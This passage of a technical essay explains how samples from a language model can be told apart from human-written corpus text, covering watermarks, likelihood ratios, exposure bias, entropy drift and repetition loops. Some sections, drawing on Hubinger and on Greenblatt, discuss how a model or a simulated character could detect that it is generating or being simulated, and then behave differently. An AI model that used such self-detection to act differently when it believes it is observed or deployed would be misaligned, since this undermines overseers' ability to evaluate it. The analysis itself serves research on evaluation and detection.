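Companies have started to use simpler versions. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) describes a method Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, which computes the seed for each token from the key and the last few tokens. When the same few tokens recur, the seed repeats too. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that this noticeably biased the answers to prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text adds a safeguard for repeated contexts that lets the watermark preserve the distribution of any single text, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*.

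In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company compares it to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice rolls. The players can't tell the difference, but someone who knows pi can check the record of the moves afterwards. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reported the same month that Google says it already marks text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI's list of supported formats included images and audio but not text.

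A watermark of this kind preserves Q, including any flaws, so a reader without the key can still look for the model's ordinary mistakes.

### What a character inside the text could use

A character in a story knows only what the text and the model's predictions supply, so it can't know the watermark key unless somebody types it into the prompt. If the model is reciting a novel, a character can't remark on being in a copy, because the text stops being a copy as soon as the character says anything new.

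The prompt is a better source of evidence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine people who run a company by having a language model simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realise that somebody is using his answers to run a company and conclude that he is in a simulation, even if his world is perfectly consistent. A date can also be a clue. If a character who knows of nothing after 2024 finds a newspaper from 2026 on the table, something is odd. In both cases the clue is in the prompt, which a person wrote before the model sampled any text.

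A character might also know what share of the world's text comes from machines. If that character noticed the telltale phrase from the earlier example in the narration, they could reasonably put the probability of a machine author at 71%. A character in a corpus story with the same phrase would have the same reason to say so.

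## How small prediction errors add up over a long text

No real model predicts perfectly, so the likelihood ratio for its text is rarely exactly 1. The ratio for a single token is usually so close to 1 that a reader learns almost nothing from it. But the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so over a few hundred tokens, slight errors can compound into strong evidence that the text came from the model.

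### Evidence grows with length

Suppose a model of the two-token language has learned that "a" has probability 0.8, when the source gives it 0.7. Each "a" in a text multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and each "b" multiplies it by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. In logarithms, an "a" adds 0.134 nats of evidence that the text is a sample, and a "b" removes 0.405. The model writes eight "a"s for every two "b"s, so its own text gains on average

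$$0.8 \times 0.134 - 0.2 \times 0.405 \approx 0.026 \text{ nats per token}$$

This average is KL(Q‖P). Over 200 tokens it adds up to 5.1 nats, which favours "sampled" by about 170 to 1. Over 20 tokens the ratio is less than 2 to 1. Doubling the length squares the ratio, so over 400 tokens it is almost 30,000 to 1.

Individual texts vary around the average, with a standard deviation of 3 nats over 200 tokens. At that length, about one sample in 20 contains so few "a"s that the ratio favors the corpus, and about one corpus text in 20 is mistaken for a sample. Both mistakes become rarer as texts get longer, because the average grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation only with its square root. At 800 tokens, each happens roughly once in 2,000 texts.

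The average never favours the corpus, whatever the model's errors. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \le \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right) \le 0$$

with equality only if Q and P are the same. A sample is therefore on average more probable under the model that wrote it than under the source. In a real language the contribution of each token depends on what came before, and KL(Q‖P) adds up the model's errors after beginnings that the model itself wrote. Log loss measures errors after beginnings from the corpus, which may be smaller.

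*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this growth to answer an argument that detection becomes impossible as machine text approaches human text. Its example is a social media account that may belong to a bot. If the total variation distance between the distributions of single machine posts and single human posts is 0.1, even the best detector ranks a random machine post above a random human one only about 60% of the time. But if the account's posts are independent, the distance between the distributions for a whole set of machine posts and a whole set of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

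Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that detection takes around 1/δ² posts, where δ is the distance for a single post. Here that is on the order of a hundred posts. The estimate is about right when two distributions differ slightly everywhere, like 0.7 and 0.8 in the two-token language. It is too high for a model that occasionally does something the source never does, because a reader can detect that after about 1/δ posts.

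Length also affects how well trained detectors work. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) reports that classifiers had more difficulty telling real continuations of a text from generated ones when the generated part was shorter.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Nobody has P for real text, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio directly. Someone who has the model can calculate the text's surprisal under Q and compare it with the model's own entropy or with the surprisal of corpus text, but neither comparison is a substitute for the likelihood ratio.

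#### Surprisal against the model's own entropy

Suppose the model has written part of a text and computed a next-token distribution q with entropy H. Plain sampling draws the next token from q, so its expected surprisal is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\bigl(-\ln q(x)\bigr) = H$$

which is simply the definition of entropy. The gap between surprisal and entropy therefore averages zero at this position, whatever the earlier tokens were. Since this is true at every position, the gap also averages zero over the whole text. P appears nowhere in the proof, so the result holds for a terrible model as well as for an exact predictor. (It does need plain sampling. If a program discards unlikely tokens before the draw, the tokens no longer come from q.)

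This limits what a model could learn by checking its own text against its own predictions. If the true probability of "a" is 0.7 but the model assigns it 0.8, the model will write "a" 80% of the time, as it predicts. The average surprisal of its text will therefore match what its predictions imply.

Corpus text can fail the check because its average surprisal can differ from the model's entropy. It is 0.139 nats per token above the entropy for the model that has learned 0.8, and 0.041 nats below for a model that has learned 0.6. The detector that Mudireddy and colleagues proposed relies on gaps like these, so it can only establish that a text did not come from the model. A text that passes may be a sample, or corpus text that happens to have an average surprisal close to the model's entropy.

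#### Surprisal against that of corpus text

The remaining comparison is between the average surprisal of samples and that of corpus texts, both measured under the model. Either average can be higher. All figures in this table are in nats per token, and the source produces "a" with probability 0.7 throughout.

| Model's probability for "a" | Surprisal of samples under the model | Model's entropy | Surprisal of corpus text under the model | Average evidence for "sampled" in a sample |
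|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.026 |

The model with 0.8 assigns its own samples a much lower average surprisal than corpus text. The model with 0.6 assigns its own samples a higher one, at 0.673 nats per token against 0.632, so they are typically less probable under the model than corpus texts of the same length are. The likelihood ratio still favours "sampled" by 0.023 nats per token, because the same samples are even less probable under the source, P, where their average surprisal is 0.696 nats.

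The model with 0.5 is the worst of the four, but its surprisal can't distinguish samples from corpus texts, because it gives every text of the same length the same probability. A reader could still detect the samples easily by counting the "a"s, since 100 tokens of this model's text favour "sampled" by about 6,000 to 1 on average.

Researchers compare samples with corpus text in this way when they measure whether a model's entropy drifts as it generates text. Drift shows that Q differs from P, but Q and P aren't necessarily equal if there is no drift.

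### Low loss and conspicuous samples

A model's log loss exceeds the source's entropy by KL(P‖Q), where P is the source's distribution and Q is the model's. This excess can be nearly zero even when the model does not write nearly perfect text. Greenblatt's *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* gives two constructions in which this happens.

#### A token that the corpus never contains

We can extend an existing language model with a token that never occurs in the corpus, just as we added a third token, "c", to the two-token language earlier. If the model gives the new token a probability of 1% after every beginning, its log loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token.

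In a sample, each draw has a 1% chance of producing the new token. The chance of avoiding it for 1,000 tokens is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so 99.996% of samples of that length contain the token and can be identified as not coming from the source. In Greenblatt's version, the model then repeats the token forever. Developers could make it do anything else at this point without changing the loss, because the corpus contains no examples of what should follow the token.

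The chance that a sample of n tokens doesn't contain the new token is about e to the power of −0.01n, and the 0.01 equals the extra loss. This match is an instance of Varshney and colleagues' result on how quickly a detector's misses become rarer as the text gets longer. Cutting the new token's probability to 0.01% would cut the extra loss a hundredfold, but the token would still appear, typically after about 10,000 tokens instead of 100.

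Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact model, since lowering the probability of a token that never occurs always lowers the loss. But training may stop while a model still gives a little probability to many kinds of text that the source never produces. Each of these errors adds almost nothing to the loss on the corpus, though a long enough sample will probably contain at least one of them.

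#### A hash followed by its input

The other construction needs no extra token. A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose every text in the corpus begins with a 30-token hash, followed by the 30 random tokens it was computed from. Whoever made the corpus could write such texts easily by choosing the random tokens first and then putting their hash in front.

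A model that writes from left to right has to begin with the hash, which is easy because hashes look random and any 30 tokens will do. The model must then find an input with this hash, which would mean reversing the hash function. It can't feasibly do that, so it has to guess most of the remaining tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that its guesses match the hash is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

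Once all 60 tokens are in the context, a network that can compute the hash can check whether the two halves match. They always match in the corpus and practically never match in the model's own samples, so the model could use the check to detect that it is generating. Training would not determine what the model does after a mismatch, since no training text contains one. Two models could have exactly the same log loss even if one continued the text sensibly and the other output nonsense or a statement that it was a language model.

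This model is much further from exact than the one with the extra token. An exact predictor could predict the input from the hash, so its loss over the 60 tokens would be more than 5 nats per token lower than this model's. But if nobody can reverse the hash, no feasible training could remove this difference, and this model's loss would be as low as any real model's.

The construction shows that a network with low loss can contain a hidden check, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. A network gains nothing on this corpus by comparing the two halves, because the comparison always gives the same result. It might gain something on a messier corpus, where a failed check could be a sign, for example, that the author was careless and would make more mistakes. A network that learned the check for that reason could then also apply it to its own text.

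### Checking and writing

The hash is an extreme case of the asymmetry that makes Hubinger and colleagues expect discrimination to be "structurally easier" than generation. Their example is factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Anyone given the two primes can check them with one multiplication, but nobody has published them.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that the opposite may hold for some classes of problems. Pseudorandom numbers are a good candidate. A short program can produce them from a secret seed, and no feasible test is thought to distinguish them from truly random ones. If a source wrote random digits, a model that used such a program to produce its own could be very far from exact, and no real reader could tell.

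Cao and Vempala make the factoring example precise. Their source produces sentences that state the two prime factors of a number, where the primes are random and about a quarter as long as the sentence. A program that picks the primes first can reproduce this source exactly in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the sentence's length. If factoring is hard, left-to-right models that run in polynomial time can't do this. Once the numbers are long enough, the total variation distance between such a model and the source is at least 0.99, so a single sentence would nearly always tell them apart.

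Ordinary prose rarely contains prime factorisations or hashes, but it does contain milder versions of the same problem. A mathematical paper states its theorem in the abstract, which the author usually writes after finding the proof. A detective novel plants early clues to a solution that the author chose before starting to write. A model that writes these texts in order has to commit to a theorem or a set of clues and then find a proof or solution that fits. Some models may be able to do this, in which case the argument from hardness no longer applies to that text. Examples from cryptography can't show how much ordinary text remains easier to check than to write, which is an empirical question.

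#### The hardness is an assumption

Cao and Vempala explicitly assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor products of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. Nobody has proved this, or proved that any hash function is infeasible to reverse. A proof of either claim would also settle whether P equals NP.

In 2026, AI models overturned some assumptions of this kind. In October, The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 25-year-old conjecture about how long certain puzzles take to solve. In late November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems, which underlie some of the newest encryption standards. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum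 computers, although the algorithm is too slow to be practical.

So far, no publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor large numbers quickly. The assumption that factoring is hard has only ever concerned ordinary computers, because a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly with Shor's algorithm. Rumours spread in November that an AI company had found a fast method for ordinary computers, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, Anthropic's papers don't concern RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring being hard.

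Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack on one form of RSA that reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first send billions of queries to a device that holds the key, so the attack doesn't help someone who has only a number to factor.

Some discoveries remain secret, so someone may already know more about factoring than the public does. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that in December the US National Security Agency called unpublished findings by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint government statement denied any immediate and widespread danger.

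If factoring turned out to be easy, Hubinger and colleagues would need another example, but Greenblatt's hash example would still work. Such asymmetries would disappear only if everything easy to check were also easy to find.

### What a low loss does guarantee

A low log loss rules out many of the tests readers could use to detect samples, and we can identify which ones, even though Greenblatt's constructions might suggest that the loss has little to do with detection.

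#### Turning a test into a better model

*Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) asks why training a model to fool a detector had worked well for images but had so little success with text. The paper argues that for text, this training is a roundabout way of lowering the log loss.

Cao and Vempala's method for turning a test into a better model, described earlier, builds on one from this paper. Suppose a test gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the average score is higher by a on the model's samples than on corpus text. If we multiply the model's probability for each text by e^(−a × score), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, the log loss falls by at least a²/2.

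Suppose a test for the model that gives "a" a probability of 0.8 scores 1 for an "a" and 0 for a "b". Its advantage on a single token is 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1. The recipe multiplies 0.8 by e to the power of −0.1, which gives 0.724, and leaves the 0.2 for "b" unchanged. Rescaling the two numbers to sum to 1 gives "a" a probability of 0.784. The log loss falls from 0.639 to 0.630 nats, a larger drop than the 0.005 that the theorem guarantees. The test still has an advantage of 0.084, so developers can apply the recipe again to move the probability closer to 0.7.

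For long texts, rescaling is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore also consider tests that see a beginning from the corpus and a single next token, either the real one or the model's. Rescaling then needs only a sum over the vocabulary. Each round in which the test has an advantage of at least ε lowers the loss by at least ε²/2 per token. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the process must stop at a model that this way of finding tests can no longer distinguish from the corpus with an advantage of at least ε. The researchers tried the method on a small text generator with a vocabulary of 5,000 and a detector trained against it. The loss fell by at least as much as the theory predicted.

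*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* similarly reports that a language model fit real text much better when combined with a classifier trained to recognise the model's output.

The recipe assumes that the developers can build the improved model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show what can happen when this assumption fails, using a model of people's ages that must give every age from 0 to some maximum the same probability. Setting the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person in their example, gives the lowest log loss, because any lower maximum would give that person's age a probability of zero. But about one in six ages sampled from this model would be 100 or more, so anyone could tell its samples from a census.

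Greenblatt's hash shows that passing every next-token test is not enough either. Suppose a model sees the first 59 tokens of a 60-token corpus text. It could pass a next-token test by trying each of the 100,000 possible last tokens and choosing the one that matches the hash. When the model writes all 60 tokens itself, almost certainly no last token will match the first 59, so the text fails the check.

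#### Tests that read many tokens

Cao and Vempala extend the guarantee to tests that read a window of k tokens. They first show that any such test can be turned into a better model, but somebody has to find the test. Their main theorem removes this requirement. If a small test could distinguish the model's text from real text with an advantage of more than ε, a slightly larger network could contain both the model and the test, and its loss would be lower by at least ε²/4k nats per token. So developers can train networks of increasing size until a slightly larger one no longer lowers the loss by that much. At that point, no test up to the chosen size has an advantage above ε, including tests nobody has thought of.

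The network this requires is reasonably small, since its size grows as a power of the window length and doesn't depend on the document's length. But its running time grows exponentially with k, because the proof has the network try every possible continuation of k tokens. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for sources that write factorisations. The theorem is therefore consistent with Greenblatt's construction, where a network that passes the hash check exists but works by trying something like 10¹⁵⁰ inputs. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current chatbots, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size.

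They also prove a simpler bound that holds for every test, however clever or slow. If the model's log loss is δ nats per token above the source's entropy, a test that reads k tokens has an advantage of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\delta}{2}}$$

For the model with the never-seen token, δ is 0.01, so the advantage is at most 7% for a single token and 50% for 50 tokens. The obvious test, which looks for the new token, achieves 1% and 39%. At 200 tokens the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits detection. In general, the bound limits detection only in windows shorter than about 2/δ tokens, so halving the excess loss δ doubles that length. Nobody knows δ for real text, so nobody knows this length for an actual model.

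Both guarantees also assume that the text before each window comes from the corpus. Cao and Vempala present their main theorem as a reply to the worry that errors accumulate over a long generation, but in their definition of a test's advantage, the model supplies only the k tokens that follow the corpus text. A model that writes a whole document is continuing its own text after the first k tokens, and the guarantee for short windows no longer applies.

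## How a model's own errors change the text it has to continue

During training, a model continues only corpus text. When it writes, its input soon consists mostly of tokens it sampled itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. An exact predictor doesn't have this problem, because the openings it writes have the same distribution as openings from the corpus. For any other model, an error changes the text that all its later predictions depend on.

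A sample published by Braverman and colleagues shows how this can go. They gave a model the opening of a press release about a company called Bluepoint Games. Within a few sentences the company had become BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive, and finally BlueMountain. Real press releases rarely change the company's name halfway through, so the training text contained few examples of what follows such a change. After the first wrong name, the model was continuing an unfamiliar kind of text, and more wrong names followed. (This is an extreme case, since the researchers picked openings that had led to unusually long outputs.)

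### Two ways for an error to spread

An early error can alter the rest of a text even if every later prediction is perfect. Suppose the corpus consists of worked sums. Nine in ten authors are careful and get 1% of their lines wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 20% wrong. The chance of an error in the first line is 2.9%. An error there means the author is probably careless, so a perfect predictor then predicts a 14% chance of an error in the second line.

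Suppose a model gets the first line wrong twice as often as the source, 5.8% of the time, but predicts everything after that exactly. Its second lines contain errors 3.2% of the time instead of 2.9%. The text has drifted, but nothing after the first line gives a reader further evidence that it was sampled, because the likelihood ratio for every later token is 1.

Exposure bias can make a model's predictions less accurate after its own openings than after openings from the corpus. Each new token can then add more evidence that the text was sampled than it would in a familiar context, and can also make the next context less familiar.

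The first effect is easy to mistake for the second. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past mistakes makes more of them. The task was to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Telling models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but showing them only the most recent turns helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on model size among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and that it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. These results are good evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but they don't show that the models became worse at predicting a corpus. An exact predictor would also expect more errors from an author who had already made some.

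### A bound on accumulated error

The standard analysis of exposure bias comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. A self-driving car trained this way may drift towards the edge of the road. The expert's recordings contain few views from there, so the car steers worse and drifts farther.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied this analysis to language models. Let ε be the model's average error per token after corpus openings, measured as the KL divergence between the source's next-token distribution and the model's. Let R be the total error over T tokens when the model wrote the openings. They give the bound

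$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower end describes a model that predicts as well after its own text as after corpus text, and the upper end describes the worst case, in which one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of tokens after corpus openings. Over 100 tokens, we expect 0.1 mistakes if it always recovers, and about 4.9 if every token after the first mistake is also wrong.

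The upper end of the bound may not hold when the error is a KL divergence, because it comes from problems in which the loss at a single step is at most 1, and a KL divergence has no maximum. The lower end can fail too, because a model might happen to write openings that it predicts unusually well. R isn't the same as a reader's average evidence, KL(Q‖P), because R averages over the source's next tokens, not the model's.

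#### The measurement

To measure R, Arora and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia articles as a substitute for the source. They compared it with the smallest original GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The small model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

Under plain sampling, the total error was 39% higher than it would have been if errors had not accumulated. It was 61% higher under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, and 70% higher under *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable continuation by keeping several candidates at once.

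Arora and colleagues say the total grows nearly quadratically. But an excess of 39% is very close to the lower end of the bound, and the upper end would allow an error hundreds of times the minimum at these lengths. There is also some doubt about what the excess measures, because both networks are versions of GPT-2, and after a strange opening the Wikipedia version may be no better than the other at predicting what people would write.

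Their other result is more robust. Across different text lengths, the model's log loss had a correlation of 0.9997 with its error after corpus openings, but only 0.40 with its error per token after its own openings. Log loss can therefore easily miss a problem that appears only in generated text.

Some recent work needs no substitute source because it studies *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher" whose probabilities are known. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of Arora and colleagues' measure in this setting. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the error a student accumulates on its own text with the error it accumulates on reference answers, and reports that the gap widens as the text gets longer.

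### The dispute over whether errors accumulate

In 2019, two papers questioned whether exposure bias was a serious problem at all.

#### Evidence that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own text misleads it, replacing that text with real text should improve what it writes next. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either its own text or real text, using plain sampling. They scored the next 20 tokens, mainly by how many short word sequences those tokens shared with real articles.

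Real openings improved the scores by about 1% at most over the model's own openings, and the benefit didn't grow as the openings lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same quality scores on a scale from 0 to 5, such as 3.74 after real openings and 3.72 after the model's own. They found continuations about 3% more consistent with real openings, but this difference didn't grow with length either.

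The researchers also shuffled the words of real openings, which made the scores 6% to 10% worse, but this effect faded as the model kept writing. They called this *self-recovery* and suggested that it might prevent errors from building up.

In one of their experiments, they used a 16-layer model as the source, so they knew its probabilities exactly. They sampled a training set from it and trained a 4-layer model on the samples. By the more sensitive of two measures, the gap between the two models' next-token predictions was only about 1% to 3% larger after openings written by the small model than after openings written by the source. After shuffled openings it was almost 90% larger. The small model was a poor copy of the source, but continuing its own text didn't make its predictions much worse.

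He and colleagues also constructed a model with a large exposure bias. The source starts with "a" and "b" equally often. The model starts with "a" 90% of the time, and its next prediction is exact after "b" but has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the truth after "a". Its average distance is therefore 0.2 after the source's openings and 0.36 after its own. They think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after "b" was probably trained on more texts that begin with "b", and so should also begin with "b" more often.

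That argument is plausible for common openings, but it applies less to the many rare, strange texts that a model may produce after hundreds of tokens. Their main experiments used openings of at most 60 tokens, and they report similar results at 100. They acknowledge that their measures don't test overall quality, since a model that ignored the context when picking each word would pass.

These results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. If an excess of 39% at around 500 tokens had built up in proportion to length, it would have been only about 5% at 60 tokens.

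#### A failure of generalisation

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that nothing is wrong with training on corpus openings. The chain rule requires it, since each factor in the probability of a real text is a prediction made after real tokens. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution this way. Schmidt therefore considers exposure bias a failure to *generalise*, or predict well on text the model hasn't seen.

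He and colleagues make a similar point. If training brought KL(P‖Q) down to zero, there would be no exposure bias left to correct.

This changes where we should look for the problem but doesn't remove it. Real training leaves some gap between the model and a perfect predictor, so we still need to know how much a gap of a given size degrades a long text.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisited the quadratic worst case for imitation learning by comparing whole sequences of actions instead of adding up errors step by step. They found that a program trained by log loss need not do worse on longer tasks, as long as the total reward is on a fixed scale, the learning problem doesn't get harder with length, and one of the models available to the training process matches the expert exactly.

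Language models probably don't meet that condition. If factoring is hard, no feasible left-to-right model can match the source in the previous section's factoring example. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where no available model matches the source, in which next-token training can amplify errors. Better methods exist in principle, but the paper proves a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can improve.

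#### Simple formulas for compounding error

A popular version of the argument, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to Yann LeCun, assumes that each token has the same independent chance e of being wrong. The chance that n tokens are all correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-token texts would have no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that the errors aren't independent, because a model can look back at everything it has written. It also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on.

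*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for a task with one correct output, but it fits ordinary prose poorly, since He and colleagues saw models return to readable text after a scrambled opening.

### Entropy rises as a model writes

The clearest evidence of drift comes from Braverman and colleagues, who measured how uncertain models become as they continue their own text. They reported *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprisal in nats. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Entropy can be converted the same way.

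They gave each model corpus text to continue by plain sampling and calculated the entropy of its prediction for the 700th new token, averaged over more than 500 continuations. The table compares the result with the model's perplexity on test text. The LSTMs are recurrent networks, and the other two models are transformers, the design behind current chatbots.

| Model | Training corpus | Perplexity on test text | Perplexity after 700 tokens of its own text | Increase in nats per token |
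|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 went from choosing among the equivalent of 23.7 tokens to choosing among 61. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training or test data, so the researchers used several *New York Times* articles as its test text. The first figure is therefore a little uncertain, although it was close to the published one. The increase doesn't depend entirely on the choice of articles, because the researchers also plotted GPT-2's entropy token by token and saw it climb as the model wrote.

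These are old models, but *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same upward drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters.

#### The text becomes less predictable

Text from these models drifts toward being less predictable, although people often expect machine text to be too predictable. Under plain sampling, the average surprisal of a model's text equals its average entropy, as the previous section showed. Around the 700th token, GPT-2's samples therefore had an average surprisal of 4.11 nats per token under GPT-2 itself, compared with 3.17 for the newspaper articles. This means a typical token in its own text was about 2.6 times less probable than one in the articles.

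A detector that flags text with unusually low surprisal would miss these samples and be more likely to flag the newspaper, even though the likelihood ratio, on average, correctly favours "sampled" for GPT-2's text.

A comparison of GPT-2's surprisal with its own entropy would miss the drift too, because the two rise together.

#### Why a low log loss doesn't prevent drift

Braverman and colleagues proved a bound on how large this drift can be. Suppose a model's KL divergence from the source is at most ε nats per token, the text has T tokens, and the vocabulary has M. The total divergence over the text is then at most εT. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions with a given divergence. Applying it to surprisal gives

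$$|\text{log loss} - \text{entropy}| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

where the entropy is the average per token over the model's own texts. (The proof first mixes in a tiny share of random text, so that no text has a probability close to zero.)

Because T is inside the square root, the drift that the bound permits grows with length. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and an excess loss of only 0.0001 nats per token, the bound still allows a gap of about 4 nats per token over 700 tokens, more than four times the increase in GPT-2. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound and likewise concludes that a low log loss may give little control over what a model generates.

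Such a gap could arise if a model matched the source except for a 1-in-1,000 chance, before each token, of switching permanently to random words. This flaw would add about 0.001 nats per token to its loss on corpus text. But 63% of its 1,000-token samples would contain the switch, and about 37% of the tokens across all its samples of that length would be random. Greenblatt's model with the never-seen token works similarly, but it endlessly repeats one token, which lowers the entropy, whereas random words raise it.

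The bound describes only the worst case, and most models with a low loss could stay well below it. The measurements show that real models do drift, but far less than the bound permits.

#### Correcting the drift

If a model's entropy on its own text differs from its log loss, its predictions can be improved. Braverman and colleagues prove this by raising the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescaling. The power that gives the lowest log loss also makes the new model's entropy equal to its log loss. This again turns a test into a better model, and it is equally impractical for long texts.

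They also tried a correction that takes less compute. For each possible next token, it calculates how uncertain the model would be about the token after that, and lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high uncertainty. This cut an LSTM's perplexity on its long generations by almost 20 points. In theory, the best setting of this correction can't raise the log loss, so at least part of the drift comes from errors that ordinary training could have removed but didn't.

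### Repetition loops

A model can also have the opposite problem and repeat the same words again and again. In an example from Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 used greedy decoding to continue an article about a naval blockade. It wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then kept repeating the sentence. Each repetition was more predictable than the last, so the average surprisal fell.

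#### How a loop sustains itself

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied what happens once a loop has begun. They gave eleven post-trained models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, a context containing up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short passage, and calculated the probability that each model would write the next copy. The probability rose steeply over the first few copies and then, for most models, continued to rise slowly.

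The chance that a loop continues for another copy is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. After 200 copies, the odds of continuing at a typical token were about 400 to 1 in the model with the weakest effect, Llama-3.2-3B. If every token in a 20-token sentence had those odds, the loop would last for about 20 more copies on average. In Gemma-2-9B, which had the strongest effect, the odds were about 66 million to 1, and the loop would last for millions of copies. (Real loops can end sooner, because a single token with worse odds is enough to offer a way out.)

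Under plain sampling, the model always has some chance of leaving the loop, but that chance may be too small for it to leave before the output reaches its length limit. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables, lists and computer logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under plain sampling, meaning temperature 1 with no unlikely tokens cut off, 24 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B were still looping at the limit, compared with none of the 360 from Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, the numbers rose to 53 for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

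#### When each kind of error occurs

Entropy usually rises when a base model continues ordinary prose by plain sampling. Loops are more common when the sampling rule favours likely tokens or the format is repetitive. With their developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and 0% of prose, and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% and 7%.

The two problems can also occur together. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, plain samples from GPT-2 scored 0.19 for repeated four-token sequences, compared with 0.03 for human text and 0.90 for greedy decoding. Averaging surprisal over many samples can hide the fact that both problems are present, because a few loops with very low surprisal may cancel out part of the increase in the rest.

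#### Whether an exact predictor would loop

A loop isn't necessarily an error. Corpora contain repetitive text such as song lyrics, computer logs and badly copied web pages, so after 50 identical lines the source might well produce another, and an exact predictor would be just as likely to. As with copying, a loop is evidence of sampling only if the model starts loops more often than the source does, or stays in them longer.

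Researchers disagree about how much of the looping comes from the corpus. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two rival accounts, one in which repetition in the training text causes the looping and one in which the trained network does. Supporters of the first account trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive data and found that the more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that people rarely repeat themselves in cycles, but that training corpora often contain a lot of repetitive text.

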